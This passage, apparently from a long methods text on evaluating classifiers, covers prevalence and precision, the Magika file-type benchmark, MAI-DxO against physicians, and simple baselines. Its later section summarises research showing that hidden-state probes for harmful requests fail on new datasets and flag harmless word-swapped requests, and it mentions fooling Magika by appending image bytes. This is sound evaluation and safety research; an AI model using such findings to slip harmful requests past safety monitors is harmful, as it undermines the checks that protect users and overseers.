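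*PaperScorer* (2026) tested such a projection on models that predict whether a scientific paper will be accepted. Four of them scored between 66.0 and 73.4 percent on balanced tests. *PaperScorer* reweighted their recalls to the natural acceptance rate to project their accuracy on naturally mixed tests. The measured accuracies were between 3.1 points below and 1.0 point above the projections. That is good agreement for models that err on about three papers in ten, though both kinds of test came from the same curated source, which makes close agreement more likely. For a classifier with 99.3 percent accuracy, a projection that was off by 3 points would be off by more than four times the classifier's whole error rate.

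Reweighting can also magnify sampling error. The 70 percent recall for Markdown came from 20 notes, and its 95 percent Wilson interval runs from 48 to 85 percent. This uncertainty had little effect on overall accuracy when Markdown was 2 percent of the files. With Markdown at 50 percent, it alone puts the projected accuracy anywhere from 74 to 93 percent.

### Precision when positives are rare

The mix matters most for classifiers that search for something rare, such as malicious files or a disease. Call the cases they should flag positives and all others negatives. Let π be the prevalence (the share of positives), r the recall, and a the false-alarm rate (the share of negatives that the classifier flags). Among all cases, a share πr are correct alarms and a share (1 − π)a are false ones, so

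$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)a}.$$

Suppose a classifier is right on 99.3 percent of positives and 99.3 percent of negatives.

| Prevalence | Correct alarms per million cases | False alarms per million cases | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 496,500 | 3,500 | 99.3% |
| 10 percent | 99,300 | 6,300 | 94.0% |
| 1 percent | 9,930 | 6,930 | 58.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 993 | 6,993 | 12.4% |
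| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 6,999 | 1.4% |

Accuracy is 99.3 percent in every row, so it doesn't reveal what changes between them. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* points out that accuracy stays constant as prevalence changes only when a test does equally well on positives and negatives. Accuracy rises with prevalence if the test does better on positives and falls if it does better on negatives.

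The formula is easier to use in odds. An alarm multiplies the odds that a case is positive by r/a, here 0.993/0.007 or about 142. If one case in 1,000 is positive, the odds start at 1 to 999 and end at about 1 to 7. Precision of 90 percent requires final odds of 9 to 1, and therefore a false-alarm rate of about one in 9,000. To show that the rate is that low, by the rule of three, a developer would need to test the classifier on about 27,000 negatives without a single false alarm.

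Precision measured at one prevalence can be a badly wrong estimate of precision at another. In *Prevalence Determines Precision*, Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) used three sets of candidate times to test a detector that identifies economic announcements by their effect on stock-index futures. Announcements occurred on all of the US central bank's meeting dates, 82 percent of first Fridays of the month, and 10.5 percent of business days from the sixth to the sixteenth. Precision was 100, 91 and 18.3 percent, respectively. Averaging the first two precision figures would give an estimate of 95.5 percent for the third set, while the formula gives 17.7 percent.

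The formula's estimate was close partly because Huang and colleagues used the recall from the third set itself, about 66 percent. With the 90 percent recall found on the central bank's dates, the formula would have given about 23 percent, still far closer to the actual figure than 95.5 percent. The perfect precision on those dates was worthless as evidence because they included no negatives, which made a false alarm impossible. The detector's false-alarm rate was in fact about 36 percent.

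Prevalence can also reverse the ranking of two classifiers. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares a single detector of AI-generated images with an ensemble of several, which looks better on the benchmark. If 1 percent of images are synthetic, however, the single detector's precision is 57 percent and the ensemble's is 13 percent. The ensemble has 9.4 times the false-alarm rate, and these figures imply that it catches only about 6 percent more synthetic images. On a test with few real images, the extra false alarms would barely affect its score.

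Often nobody knows the prevalence in the new population. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift* gives a way to estimate it without labelling any new cases. With two categories, the classifier flags a share f = πr + (1 − π)a of all cases, and solving for π gives

$$\pi = \frac{f - a}{r - a}.$$

If the classifier in the table flags 0.80 percent of new cases, prevalence is about 0.1 percent. But when positives are this rare, the estimate is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the false-alarm rate is actually 0.75 percent instead of 0.70 percent, prevalence is half as high.

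### When cases within a category differ

The assumption behind all these projections fails when one population has harder cases than the other within the same category. For example, the recall for Markdown is a weighted average of the recall on long notes and on short ones, so it will be lower on a disk with more short notes, which are harder to classify.

Doctors call this the spectrum effect. A test for a disease errs most often on people close to the line between sick and healthy, so its recall and false-alarm rate depend on how many such people there are. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives a hypothetical example of a test for bacterial infection. One study takes 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 controls from its orthopaedic clinic, and the test gets 97 percent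 of each group right. From these results, a family doctor whose patients have a 10 percent rate of bacterial infection would calculate a precision of 78 percent. A second study, in a general population with the same rate, finds a recall of 72 percent and a false-alarm rate of 8 percent, for a precision of 50 percent. The doctor adjusted correctly for prevalence, but the first study had left out the doubtful cases that a family doctor sees every day.

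*Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (Pinelo, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) reports both effects for a satellite service that searches radar images for internal waves. These waves travel beneath the ocean's surface and appear in roughly one image in 20. The service's older model had a precision of 79.4 percent on a balanced test and 19.2 percent in operation. The new model had a precision of 99.6 percent on a balanced test and 92.7 percent on a test with 5 percent positives.

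Prevalence explains that second drop almost exactly. A precision of 99.6 percent means odds of 249 to 1, and going from equal numbers of the two kinds of image to 1 wave image in 20 divides those odds by 19, which gives a precision of 92.9 percent. But once the new model was in use, its precision was 79.4 percent and its recall was 66.9 percent, well short of the 80 percent minimum its developers had set. Lower prevalence cannot reduce recall, so something else had changed too. The model was worse at telling the two kinds of image apart on live images, where it ranked a random wave image above a random wave-free one 93.3 percent of the time, compared with 99.3 percent on the sealed test set.

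The mix of negatives in a test set can change a classifier's precision even when the share of positives stays the same. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, held the share of positives at 2 percent and varied only the share of difficult negatives. One detector's precision ranged from 3.9 to 11.7 percent.

The weighted average can account for such differences if the categories are divided more finely, into short and long notes or mild and severe cases. But the test set has to contain some cases from every group. Dunn and Beltran (2026), in *Beyond survivorship bias*, describe models that predict whether a candidate drug is safe. Chemists have long discarded some kinds of molecule as too risky before testing them, so there are no results to show how well the models judge those kinds, and reweighting the results for other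 molecules can't show it either. Likewise, the new classifier would score 99.9 percent on a test set of only easy files, and you could not tell from that score that it gets 93.9 percent on hard ones.

### Balanced or natural sampling

Developers can give every category the same number of test cases, or take cases in the proportions in which they occur naturally. Accuracy and precision measured on a natural sample directly predict what users will see. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) argues that test sets should resemble real data as closely as possible, because too many positives in a test set inflate precision. It makes an exception where this is impractical, as with a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where each positive case in the test set would require about 10,000 labelled negatives. It then suggests recalculating precision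 for the real prevalence, or plotting it over a range of prevalences.

Natural sampling yields very few examples of rare categories. If one case in 1,000 is positive, a natural test of 10,000 cases has about ten positives, and even a classifier that catches all ten could have a true recall as low as 74 percent. A balanced test of the same size has 5,000 positives. Balancing also avoids favouring one kind of user. Fratantonio and colleagues gave all file types equal weight in Magika's test because no single natural mix fits every user. Social media sites receive mostly images and videos, while document-signing services receive mostly PDFs.

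A sample is also natural only with respect to its source. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) evaluates classifiers that detect attacks on networks of connected devices. Its "natural" test set has 3.09 million observations, of which 94.7 percent are attacks. That share matches the collection the test set came from, but a network in ordinary use would be very unlikely to see it. A file collection made up mostly of PDFs has the same limitation. The study also reports results on a balanced test set, with the same models and thresholds, so readers can see which conclusions depend on the share of attacks.

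Balanced tests also have weaknesses. Equal weighting can let small categories sway an average. In work by Zhang and colleagues, two defect types with nine test images between them moved an average over seven types by 22.9 points. A balanced test can also have too few negatives to rule out a low but important false-alarm rate. A perfect score on 5,000 positives and 5,000 negatives is compatible with a false-alarm rate of 0.06 percent. At that rate, precision could be as low as 62 percent where one case in 1,000 is positive.

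Weighting all categories equally can also distort the picture of how often failures happen. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) multiplies the rates at which language models fail to refuse harmful requests by how common each kind of request is in a collection of real chats. For Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro, the failure rates for four kinds of harm lay between 8 and 30 percent. After weighting, they ranged from 0.004 to 1.8 percent, so the highest was more than 400 times the lowest. The frequency estimates are coarse, and the weighting ignores severity, so a rare failure could still be the worst one.

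Developers can often combine the two designs by sampling easy and hard files evenly and weighting the results afterwards. Suppose 10 percent of files in use are hard and there is money to label 1,000. With a natural sample, the standard error of the new classifier's accuracy is 0.26 points. With 500 easy and 500 hard files, weighted 90 to 10, it is 0.17 points, and a natural sample would need about 2,500 files to match that. Labeling more hard files helps because most of the uncertainty comes from them. The developer needs to know the true share of hard files and has to draw each kind at random from the population where the classifier will be used.

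Publishing the results for each category makes the choice of design less important. A reader can calculate any row of this section's first table from 99.9 and 93.9 percent, but can't recover either figure from 99.3 alone. Opitz recommends listing every category's recall when there are only a few categories, since recall carries over to new data better than precision does. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) warns that when positives are rare, the sampling error in such rates is often too large to ignore, so the list should also include the number of cases behind each rate. A reader can recalculate accuracy from recall alone, but recalculating every category's precision takes the full confusion table, because precision also depends on which categories the classifier confuses.

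## Direct comparisons with existing tools and human experts

A direct comparison runs a new classifier and the method it would replace on the same cases. This is the best evidence of whether the new one is an improvement. But the evaluator must make many small decisions about how to treat the older method, and just one of them can change its score by more than the difference between the two methods.

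### The Magika benchmark

Fratantonio and colleagues collected 26.5 million files of 113 types to train Magika and compare it with older tools. Source code, configuration files and other text came mainly from GitHub, where programmers share their code. Programs, archives and office documents came mainly from VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files for malware. The test set contained about 10,000 files of each type, 1.2 million in all.

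The researchers ran four existing tools on the same files. The `file` command, TrID and ExifTool (originally a tool for images) match files against stored patterns. The fourth, guesslang, is a learned classifier for programming languages that the code editor VS Code uses. The researchers ran `file` both with its ordinary descriptions and with an option that prints a MIME type, a standard label such as `application/pdf`. The table gives average F1 scores in percent.

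| Tool | Types supported | Binary, supported | Text, supported | All supported | All 113 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `file` | 97 | 92 | 67 | 84 | 72 |
| `file`, MIME option | 91 | 96 | 68 | 88 | 70 |
| ExifTool | 52 | 93 | 70 | 87 | 39 |
| TrID | 91 | 93 | 68 | 87 | 70 |
| guesslang | 29 | – | 77 | 77 | 19 |
| Magika | 113 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 99 |

Magika's average is 99 percent, against 88 for the best existing tool on the types that tool supports. The gain over the best tool is 4 points on binary types and 22 on text types. If types that a tool doesn't support count as failures, the gains are 9 and 47 points. (The paper's conclusion gives 12 points for text, but its tables show that this is the gain over all supported types together.)

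Magika and the older tools all scored 100 percent on PDF, PNG and JPEG, so there was no room for improvement on these very common formats. On old Word documents (DOC) and modern Excel sheets (XLSX), Magika scored 99 percent and the best older tool scored 100, but these scores are rounded and the actual gap may be much smaller than a point. Magika made its big gains on formats like Markdown (45 points), Visual Basic code (49) and INI configuration files (52).

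Even the 4-point gain on binary types comes from only a few formats. With the MIME option, `file` averages 96 over 64 binary types, so its scores fall short of 100 by about 256 points in total. It scored 4 percent on Apple disk images, 31 on files of random bytes, 56 on Zip archives, 64 on Java packages and 80 on Android apps, and these five types seem to account for nearly all of the shortfall. Someone who handles none of them would gain almost nothing on binary files by switching to Magika.

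To check how stable the result was, Fratantonio and colleagues split the test set at random into ten parts. Average accuracy was 99.19 percent, plus or minus 0.03. With about 120,000 files in each part, the textbook standard error is 0.026 points, so such a small spread was to be expected. The experiment confirms that sampling error is tiny, but it doesn't test the effect of composition, because a random tenth of a test set has nearly the same mix as the whole. Each part had about 1,000 files of every type, from the same two sources and with the same screening. Accuracy could be much lower than in any of the ten parts on a collection full of Markdown, HTML and plain text, where Magika's F1 scores were 92, 94 and 84.

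### Which file types count

Fratantonio and colleagues counted a type as unsupported by a tool if the tool never gave that answer for any of the 1.2 million files. One set of averages leaves out unsupported types, and the other scores them as zero. The second average is therefore roughly the first multiplied by the share of types the tool supports. For `file`, this gives 84 × 97/113, or about 72.

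The ranking of the older tools depends on whether they are scored on supported types or on all types. With the MIME option, `file` scores higher than in its default mode on supported types (88 to 84) but lower on all types (70 to 72). Guesslang's score drops the most, from 77 on supported types to 19 on all types, because it identifies programming languages and 70 of the 113 types are binary. Nobody would use it on binary files, so the score of 19 is of very little use to a prospective user.

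The averages over supported types are also hard to compare, because they cover different files for different tools. ExifTool and TrID both score 87, but ExifTool's average covers 52 types and TrID's covers 91. The difference between a supported and an unsupported type can be small. `file` scored 1 percent on PowerShell scripts, which lowers its average, but its failure to recognise any Rust files does not, because Rust counts as unsupported.

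"All types" here means all types that Magika supports. The researchers started from the 50 most common file extensions on each of their two platforms, added others they considered important, and trained Magika on the whole list, so it covers every type in the comparison. `file` also recognises many formats that are not on the list, such as the saved games of particular video games, but these did not count towards its score. If the list had been drawn from the rules of `file`, Magika would have been the tool scoring zero on types it does not support.

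Supporting extra formats can even lower a tool's score on such a test, because any file the tool assigns to one of them counts as an error. *LibMagic, Yara, TrID, Magika…* (Albertini, 2024), a set of slides by one of Magika's developers, describes an extreme case. PrintFox is a 1980s image format for the Commodore 64 home computer, and its files have no signature except a single letter at the start. TrID supports the format and has labelled 1.8 million files on VirusTotal as PrintFox, but only a handful really are. A classifier that doesn't support PrintFox can't make that mistake. It will also misidentify every real PrintFox file, but this affects very few users beyond computing museums.

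### Settings and labels

An existing tool's accuracy can depend heavily on the options it is run with. The standard Unix tool `file` scored 1 percent on old Word documents in its default mode and 100 percent with the MIME option. For old Excel sheets, the scores were 12 and 99 percent. The default mode did better on Python (94 percent against 87) and random bytes (75 against 31). Fratantonio and colleagues reported both modes and compared Magika with the better one, which was fair to `file`. If they had tested only the default, a reader would have concluded that `file` cannot recognise old Word documents.

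The researchers also had to translate every tool's answers into common labels. `file` alone describes XML documents in at least three ways, and the wording can change between versions without notice. One tool's list of MIME types contains the misspelling "text/pyton". They grouped the answers by frequency and wrote translation rules by hand until these covered 99 percent of the outputs. Correct answers among the other 1 percent would have counted as errors. This can't have lowered the tools' average scores much, but it could matter for a single rare type.

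Answers that are correct but less specific than the label are harder to judge. A Java package is a Zip archive, so "Zip" is a correct answer, but the scoring counts it as a miss for Java packages and a false alarm for Zip archives. Labelling a script "ASCII text" raises the same problem. Whether these answers should count as errors depends on the use. A virus scanner that unpacks every archive anyway would lose little from the answer "Zip", while a code editor can do nothing with "ASCII text".

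guesslang has the opposite problem, because it cannot answer "unknown". Given text in no programming language, it names one anyway, and it scored 0 percent on plain text. VS Code's developers ran into this too and wrote extra rules into the editor that penalise the types prone to false alarms. A test of guesslang on its own therefore understates what users of the editor get. Magika has such a safeguard built in. Its developers used separate validation files to choose a confidence threshold for each type, aiming at 99 percent precision, and below the threshold Magika answers only with a generic label for text or unknown data.

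Some of the plain-text test files, and all the "unknown" ones, were random strings that the researchers generated. Magika had trained on similar strings, and its 67-point lead on plain text is the largest in the paper's printed results. But these are only two of the 113 types. Excluding them would raise the average for `file` with the MIME option from 88 to about 89.5, so most of its gap with Magika would remain.

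### How the test files were screened

Nobody can check the labels of 26 million files by hand. Fratantonio and colleagues took each file's extension as its label, so that a file whose name ends in `.py` counted as Python, and then discarded files that failed some simple checks:

- Every file needed at least 16 bytes.
- A binary file needed the opening bytes that its type requires, such as `MZ` for a Windows program.
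- A text file could contain only text characters.
- A file from VirusTotal could not have a warning from any antivirus engine.

They avoided using existing identification tools as a check. Keeping only the files the tools agreed on would have made the test too easy, and trusting one tool would have copied its mistakes into the answer key, as happened in Bommarito's comparison with libmagic.

Still, the checks removed some hard cases, including any PDF or program with damaged or disguised opening bytes. This probably helped the pattern-matching tools most, since they look for those bytes, and it helps explain why they all scored 100 percent on PDF. The antivirus rule excluded malicious files because the people who write them often scramble the contents. Gmail runs Magika on hundreds of billions of files a week and uses it to help catch malicious attachments, but the 99 percent figure doesn't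 show how well it identifies those.

Albertini warns in his slides that Magika is "only trained on standard files" and gives PNG images with unusual openings as examples of files missing from its training. One challenge at a 2024 hacking competition was to fool Magika, and the published solution was to append the closing bytes of another image format. Albertini concludes that all such tools can be fooled to some extent. Magika would probably score below 99 percent on disguised files, but its rivals' scores would probably drop too, and the benchmark doesn't measure which would drop more.

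The screening was much weaker for text files, because text formats have no required opening bytes. A file whose name ends in `.md` stayed in the test as Markdown even if it was just a list of words. Magika's training labels were made in the same way, so it could learn how people on GitHub tend to name their files, which hand-written rules like those of `file` cannot do. The random split could also put files from one software project in both the training and test sets, as with the shuffled brain recordings described earlier. Fratantonio and colleagues acknowledge that their data may contain wrong labels and may be biased towards what GitHub and VirusTotal hold.

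These advantages are unlikely to explain more than a small part of a 22-point lead. They matter more for Magika's absolute score. If labelling habits or shared projects hide errors on 2 percent of files, Magika's error rate on other people's files is about 3 percent instead of 1. The ranking of the tools would stay the same.

### Formats outside the list

In *A first look at Magika*, the digital-preservation specialist Andy Jackson raised several objections days after Google released the tool in February 2024, when it had published its headline results but not the paper. The first release covered about 100 formats, which accounted for 97 percent of the files that Google scans. Jackson expected the other 3 percent to include thousands of formats, and he noted that the test had left them all out.

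If 97 percent of files are in formats a classifier supports and it gets 99.3 percent of those right, it correctly names at most 0.97 × 99.3 ≈ 96.3 percent of all files. It therefore fails on at least 3.7 files per 100, compared with 0.7 per 100 among supported files, and 3 of those 3.7 are in unsupported formats. Better performance on the supported formats could raise overall accuracy only to 97 percent.

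The harm from missing formats depends on how the classifier labels files in those formats. A generic "unknown" is harmless in many uses, but a confident wrong label lowers the precision of some supported type. Jackson tried a few such files in Magika's web demonstration, which identified MOV videos as MP4 and an MPEG video as an icon file, apparently with high confidence. If an archive has one MOV video for every two MP4 videos and the classifier labels them all MP4, its precision for MP4 is at most 67 percent, regardless of its benchmark results. Jackson stresses that his trial was not systematic, so it shows that this kind of error happens but not how often. The random bytes in the benchmark are a poor substitute for real files in unsupported formats, because real files have structure and may closely resemble a supported format.

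Jackson also objected that the results would depend heavily on the mix of formats in a collection. Fratantonio and colleagues defend their balanced test by arguing that an unbalanced one can hide a failure on a rare type, and they leave it to users to reweight the results. This is a good answer for the formats on the list, provided that files within each format are alike everywhere. Jackson doubts that they are, since he expects web pages stored on Google Drive to differ from those in emails or web archives. Reweighting doesn't help with formats that are not on the list, because the test has no results for them.

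His remaining complaint was that the comparison omitted GitHub Linguist, which he considered better suited to text formats than the tools Google had chosen. The 22-point gain on text is relative to guesslang and could be smaller relative to a more accurate tool. The researchers also left out the learned classifiers from earlier academic work, partly because these had reported accuracies of only 53 to 84 percent. Several of those figures were for file fragments, which are harder to identify than whole files, so they are weak evidence that Magika would have been more accurate.

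### The same score on a harder task

Fratantonio and colleagues still report about 99 percent for Magika 1.0 (November 2025), although it covers more than 200 file types. Google names five pairs of similar formats that the new version can tell apart, including comma-separated and tab-separated tables, and two variants of JSON.

Splitting a category makes a test harder even if the files don't change. If a classifier can't distinguish two types and always labels both as the first, its score doesn't suffer while the pair counts as one type. Once the types are separate, with equally many files in each, the first has a recall of 100 percent and a precision of 50 percent, for an F1 of 67 percent, and the second has an F1 of zero. Five such pairs in a test of 200 types lower the average F1 by 3.3 points. A classifier that stays at about 99 percent must have learned most of these distinctions, so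 the newer figure indicates a better classifier than the older one.

It also means that nobody can directly compare the 99 percent from 2025 with the 88 percent that the best older tool scored in 2024. Someone would have to run the older tools on the new test, where their scores could rise or fall. They might miss the finer distinctions, but the longer list of formats might also include some for which they have good rules.

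Google could not find thousands of real examples of each rare format, so it had its language model Gemini generate training files by translating existing files from one format to another. If the test files for those formats were made the same way, they were probably easier to classify than real ones. Someone who depends on a rare format should try the classifier on real files before relying on its average score.

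### Physicians as the existing method

In medicine, the existing method is usually a person's judgment. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which a language model plays a panel of doctors. It starts with a short description of a patient, asks questions, orders tests and then commits to a diagnosis. It can name any disease instead of choosing from a fixed list, so it isn't strictly a classifier, but comparing its accuracy with a doctor's involves the same decisions.

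One part of the test was 304 very hard cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and the other was more ordinary emergency cases. The accuracies below come from EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians | Physicians' errors for each error of MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard, physicians without references | 83% | 22% | 4.6 |
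| Very hard, physicians with references | 83% | 36% | 3.8 |
| Typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 2.7 |

Physicians' scores rose from 22 to 36 percent when they could use textbooks and online references. An earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), had not allowed these aids. The researchers tested 21 American and British physicians with a median of 12 years' experience and told them not to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. The physicians averaged 19.9 percent, and the best of them reached 41. The researchers described MAI-DxO, at 80 percent, as four times as accurate. By the time of the *Science* paper, Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) put the advantage at more than twice. The advantage shrank because the comparison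 had become fairer, not because MAI-DxO had become worse.

Nori and colleagues imposed the ban because the cases are available online, so a physician with a search engine could look up the published answer. Some of the 36 percent may therefore come from physicians looking up answers, unless the later study blocked those pages. The language model could have a similar advantage if it had seen the cases in training. Nori and colleagues checked for this in 2025 with the 56 most recent cases, most of them published after the models' training data ended, and MAI-DxO did about as well on these as on the older ones.

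Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, criticised the 2025 version for denying physicians textbooks, imaging resources and colleagues, which are a normal part of medical practice. They also considered 21 generalists too few for broad conclusions. The later result shows that references alone close 14 of the 61 points between MAI-DxO and the unaided physicians. The 21 physicians made 764 diagnoses. Diagnoses by one physician are not independent, but even if the true standard error is three times what the simple formula gives, the physicians' average is uncertain by only about 9 points. That is too imprecise to rank groups of doctors, but more than precise enough to establish a 60-point gap between MAI-DxO and generalists working under those conditions.

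The comparisons still don't include doctors working with colleagues. All the physicians in the 2025 study were generalists, and the *Science* study also tested individuals rather than specialist teams. A family doctor who refers a baffling patient to the right specialist has done the job well, but the test had no option to refer and would have counted this as a failure. This resembles scoring guesslang on plain text, except that here the test removed the option to decline. Nori and colleagues asked whether the proper comparison is with one physician or with a whole hospital's generalists and specialists. They thought it unrealistic to expect any single doctor to master the full range of these cases.

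The 2025 test had a similar omission to Magika's. None of the patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the researchers could not measure how often MAI-DxO diagnoses a disease the patient doesn't have. The later emergency cases are closer to ordinary practice, and the lead on them is smaller, at 33 points instead of 47. In a family doctor's surgery, where many patients have nothing serious, the lead could be smaller still or even reverse, but neither set of cases is enough to tell.

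MAI-DxO can also be compared with o3 alone, the OpenAI language model, released in 2025, that was used for most of that year's results. With a short, plain prompt and no panel of simulated doctors, o3 scored 78.6 percent. The standard version of MAI-DxO scored 81.9 percent. The difference was not statistically significant, but MAI-DxO cut the estimated cost of tests from $7,850 to $4,735 per case. Almost all of the large lead over physicians therefore came from the language model, and the panel mainly reduced the cost of tests.

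### What a fair comparator is owed

Researchers should run an existing tool with its best settings, chosen on cases outside the test set. The best existing method may also be a combination of tools. Someone could use `file` for binary formats and guesslang for code, and many people probably do something similar. The Magika paper gives results for 46 types, along with Magika's lead over whichever older tool did best on each. That lead averages 14 points, with a median of 9. No real combination could do quite as well as picking the best tool for every type in advance, so 14 points is a cautious estimate of what Magika adds on those types for a user who already has all the other tools. When every type is counted, Magika leads the best single tool by 27 points, about twice as much.

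The existing method should also keep its usual aids, unless the question is how well it works without them. This is difficult when an aid reveals the correct answers. In file identification, the most common aid is the file's name. A program that looked only at the extension would score close to 100 percent on Magika's test, because the labels came from the extensions. The benchmark therefore cannot show whether Magika is better than trusting file names, as much software does. GitHub Linguist, which normally uses the name as well, would have had to run without it. The same problem arises when physicians are tested on a published case that they can search for. The solution in both fields is to use new cases with answers from an independent source, such as files that someone has opened to establish their type, or patients whose diagnosis nobody has published.

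Comparing two tools that support different formats requires at least two scores, one on the formats that both support and one on all the formats that either supports. An accuracy score may also leave out some of what an older tool does. For example, `file` reports the version of a PDF and its number of pages, and Magika does not. Jackson points out that archivists usually want to know the version of a format, so for them Magika could not replace the older tools even if it were perfectly accurate.

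Both methods should be tested on the same cases and scored by the same rule. Nori and colleagues scored their AI systems on all 304 cases but the physicians only on the 56 most recent. They also reported the AI results on those 56 separately, and these were slightly better than the results on all 304, so the AI systems had not gained from the mismatch. A language model judged whether each diagnosis was close enough to the published one. When physicians regraded 112 of the diagnoses, half from MAI-DxO and half from doctors, they disagreed with the language model on five. Errors at that rate could change the ranking of two systems a few points apart, but the gap between MAI-DxO and the physicians was too large for that.

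The comparison should also include speed. When processing many files at once, `file` takes 0.75 milliseconds per file and Magika takes 5.77. For a single file, including the time to start the program, `file` takes about 5 milliseconds and Magika about 87. Magika's developers set a limit of 100 milliseconds for that case, and few people would notice the difference. But restarting the tool for each of a million files would take about a day with Magika and an hour and a half with `file`.

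An old method and a new one can often be used together. Jackson suggests running an established tool first to identify the formats that are easy to recognise, and passing only the remaining files to something like Magika. Evaluating this arrangement means testing the pair together, because Magika will be less accurate on those files than on all files. The same is true of a doctor who consults MAI-DxO. We can't infer from the 83 percent or the 36 percent how often the two would be right together, since that depends on whether the doctor can recognise when the system is wrong.

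## Experiments that add a very simple baseline

Comparing a classifier with the tool it would replace shows whether it makes fewer errors, but not how it reaches its answers. To investigate that, researchers can run the same test on a method too crude to have the ability they credit to the classifier. If a program that only counts words scores 97 percent on a test of understanding, a score of 97 percent on that test is no evidence of understanding. The crude method need not be useful to anyone. For Magika, this baseline could be a program that uses only file extensions. Unlike the rule that always forecasts "no tornado", such a method uses the input, so it can find any easy clue in the test.

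### One-attribute rules

Holte (1993) made an early argument for such baselines in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*. His program, 1R, classifies every case by a single attribute. For each value of an attribute, it predicts the most common category among the training cases with that value. It divides numerical attributes into intervals first. It then keeps the attribute that gives the fewest training errors. Holte compared 1R with C4, then a leading program for learning decision trees, which can combine many attributes, on 16 datasets that were popular in machine-learning research. The accuracies for five of them appear below, in percent.

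| Dataset | Always naming the commonest category | 1R | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 33.3 | 93.5 | 93.8 |
| Mushrooms, edible or poisonous | 51.8 | 98.4 | 100.0 |
| Thyroid disease | 95.2 | 97.2 | 99.1 |
| Soybean diseases | 36.2 | 81.0 | 97.5 |
| Chess endgames | 52.2 | 67.6 | 99.2 |

On average, 1R scored 5.7 points below C4, but much of that gap came from the chess and soybean datasets. On the other 14 datasets, the average gap was 3.1 points. Holte proposed that researchers compare new results with the best one-attribute rule instead of with always predicting the most common category, which is usually too easy to beat.

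The two failures are as informative as the successes, because a reader can't tell from C4's scores alone whether a dataset requires combining attributes. C4's 99.2 percent on chess endgames requires it, since no single attribute comes close to that accuracy, while its 93.8 percent on irises requires almost nothing beyond one measurement of the flower.

A reply, *In Defense of C4.5*, objected that the difference between the programs was small in absolute terms but still significant. In *Elaboration on Two Points* (2006), Holte explained that he had wanted people to start with the simplest rules and move on to complex ones only if the simple ones proved inadequate, and that he had never meant them to throw out complex rules.

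### Detectors of harmful requests

Developers of language models want to catch dangerous requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions, before the model answers. One method needs little extra computation because it uses numbers the model already produces. As the model reads a request, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every word or piece of a word. A probe is a small classifier trained on these lists, while the language model stays unchanged. Several research groups had reported that probes separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly.

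In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) first reproduced this result. They combined one collection of harmful requests with one of harmless requests, using at most 500 from each, and kept 20 percent of the total for testing. Their probes read the last layer's hidden state at the end of the request. Accuracy was above 98 percent for every model and every pair of collections.

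They then trained and tested Naive Bayes on the same cases. This method counts how often each word occurs in the harmful and the harmless training requests. To classify a new request, it combines the evidence from each word as if the words were independent. It has no access to the language model and ignores word order, unless it counts short sequences of words. Using single words or pairs, it scored between 84 and 100 percent, mostly above 95.

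The test was easy partly because each category came from its own source. Anything that distinguishes the sources, such as length, phrasing or topics, also distinguishes harmful from harmless. If the harmless collection consists of trivia questions, a classifier can do well by recognising trivia questions. Probes on the models' first layer, where little processing has taken place, already scored 94 to 98 percent.

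But word counts do carry some information about harm. The word "bomb" is some evidence of a dangerous request, so Naive Bayes may have learned harmful vocabulary as well as quirks of the sources. We can't tell from its score how much it used each, or whether the probes used the same clues, so Wang and colleagues ran further experiments on the probes.

In one experiment, the probes were trained on one collection of harmful requests and tested on two others, HarmBench and AdvBench. The 14 probes caught between 0 and 30.5 percent of the harmful requests in HarmBench and between 0.4 and 43.4 percent of those in AdvBench. They correctly classified as harmless 79 to 95 percent of the requests in Dolly, an unfamiliar harmless collection. A badly placed alarm threshold can't fully explain the low detection rates, because 9 of the 14 probes flagged a smaller share of HarmBench's harmful requests than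 of Dolly's harmless ones.

In another experiment, the researchers had the language model GPT-4o replace the harmful content with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes, which had flagged at least 98.6 percent of the original requests, still flagged 63 to 92 percent of the harmless versions.

Naive Bayes on word counts showed only that a probe could pass the test without recognising harm, whereas the swap showed that these probes do respond heavily to something else. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions, the probes accepted 83 to 100 percent of them, so the original phrasing seems to have caused most of the false alarms. The experiment lacks a test that rephrases the harmful originals too and checks whether the probes still catch them.

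The exact rates depend on some strange sentences. GPT-4o was instructed to write replacements that resemble the original words, and one of the examples turned "launder money" into "lauder clothes". Ordinary users don't write that, and a probe that has to choose between two familiar kinds of text may be unreliable on a third. XSTest provides more natural evidence. It includes harmless requests with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), and the probes flagged 40 to 80 percent of those. These requests were chosen to provoke false alarms, so the rate in ordinary use would be lower.

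The language models themselves did much better when the researchers asked them whether a request was safe, with 96.5 to 100 percent correct on four of the collections. Those are the same easy collections, but the models had no training examples from which to learn the difference between the sources. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models can recognise harm and that the probes fail to use this ability. A follow-up, *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), found that probes separate harmful from harmless requests better across datasets if the model is first told to classify the input, though it does not claim to have closed the gap.

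### Ties on one test

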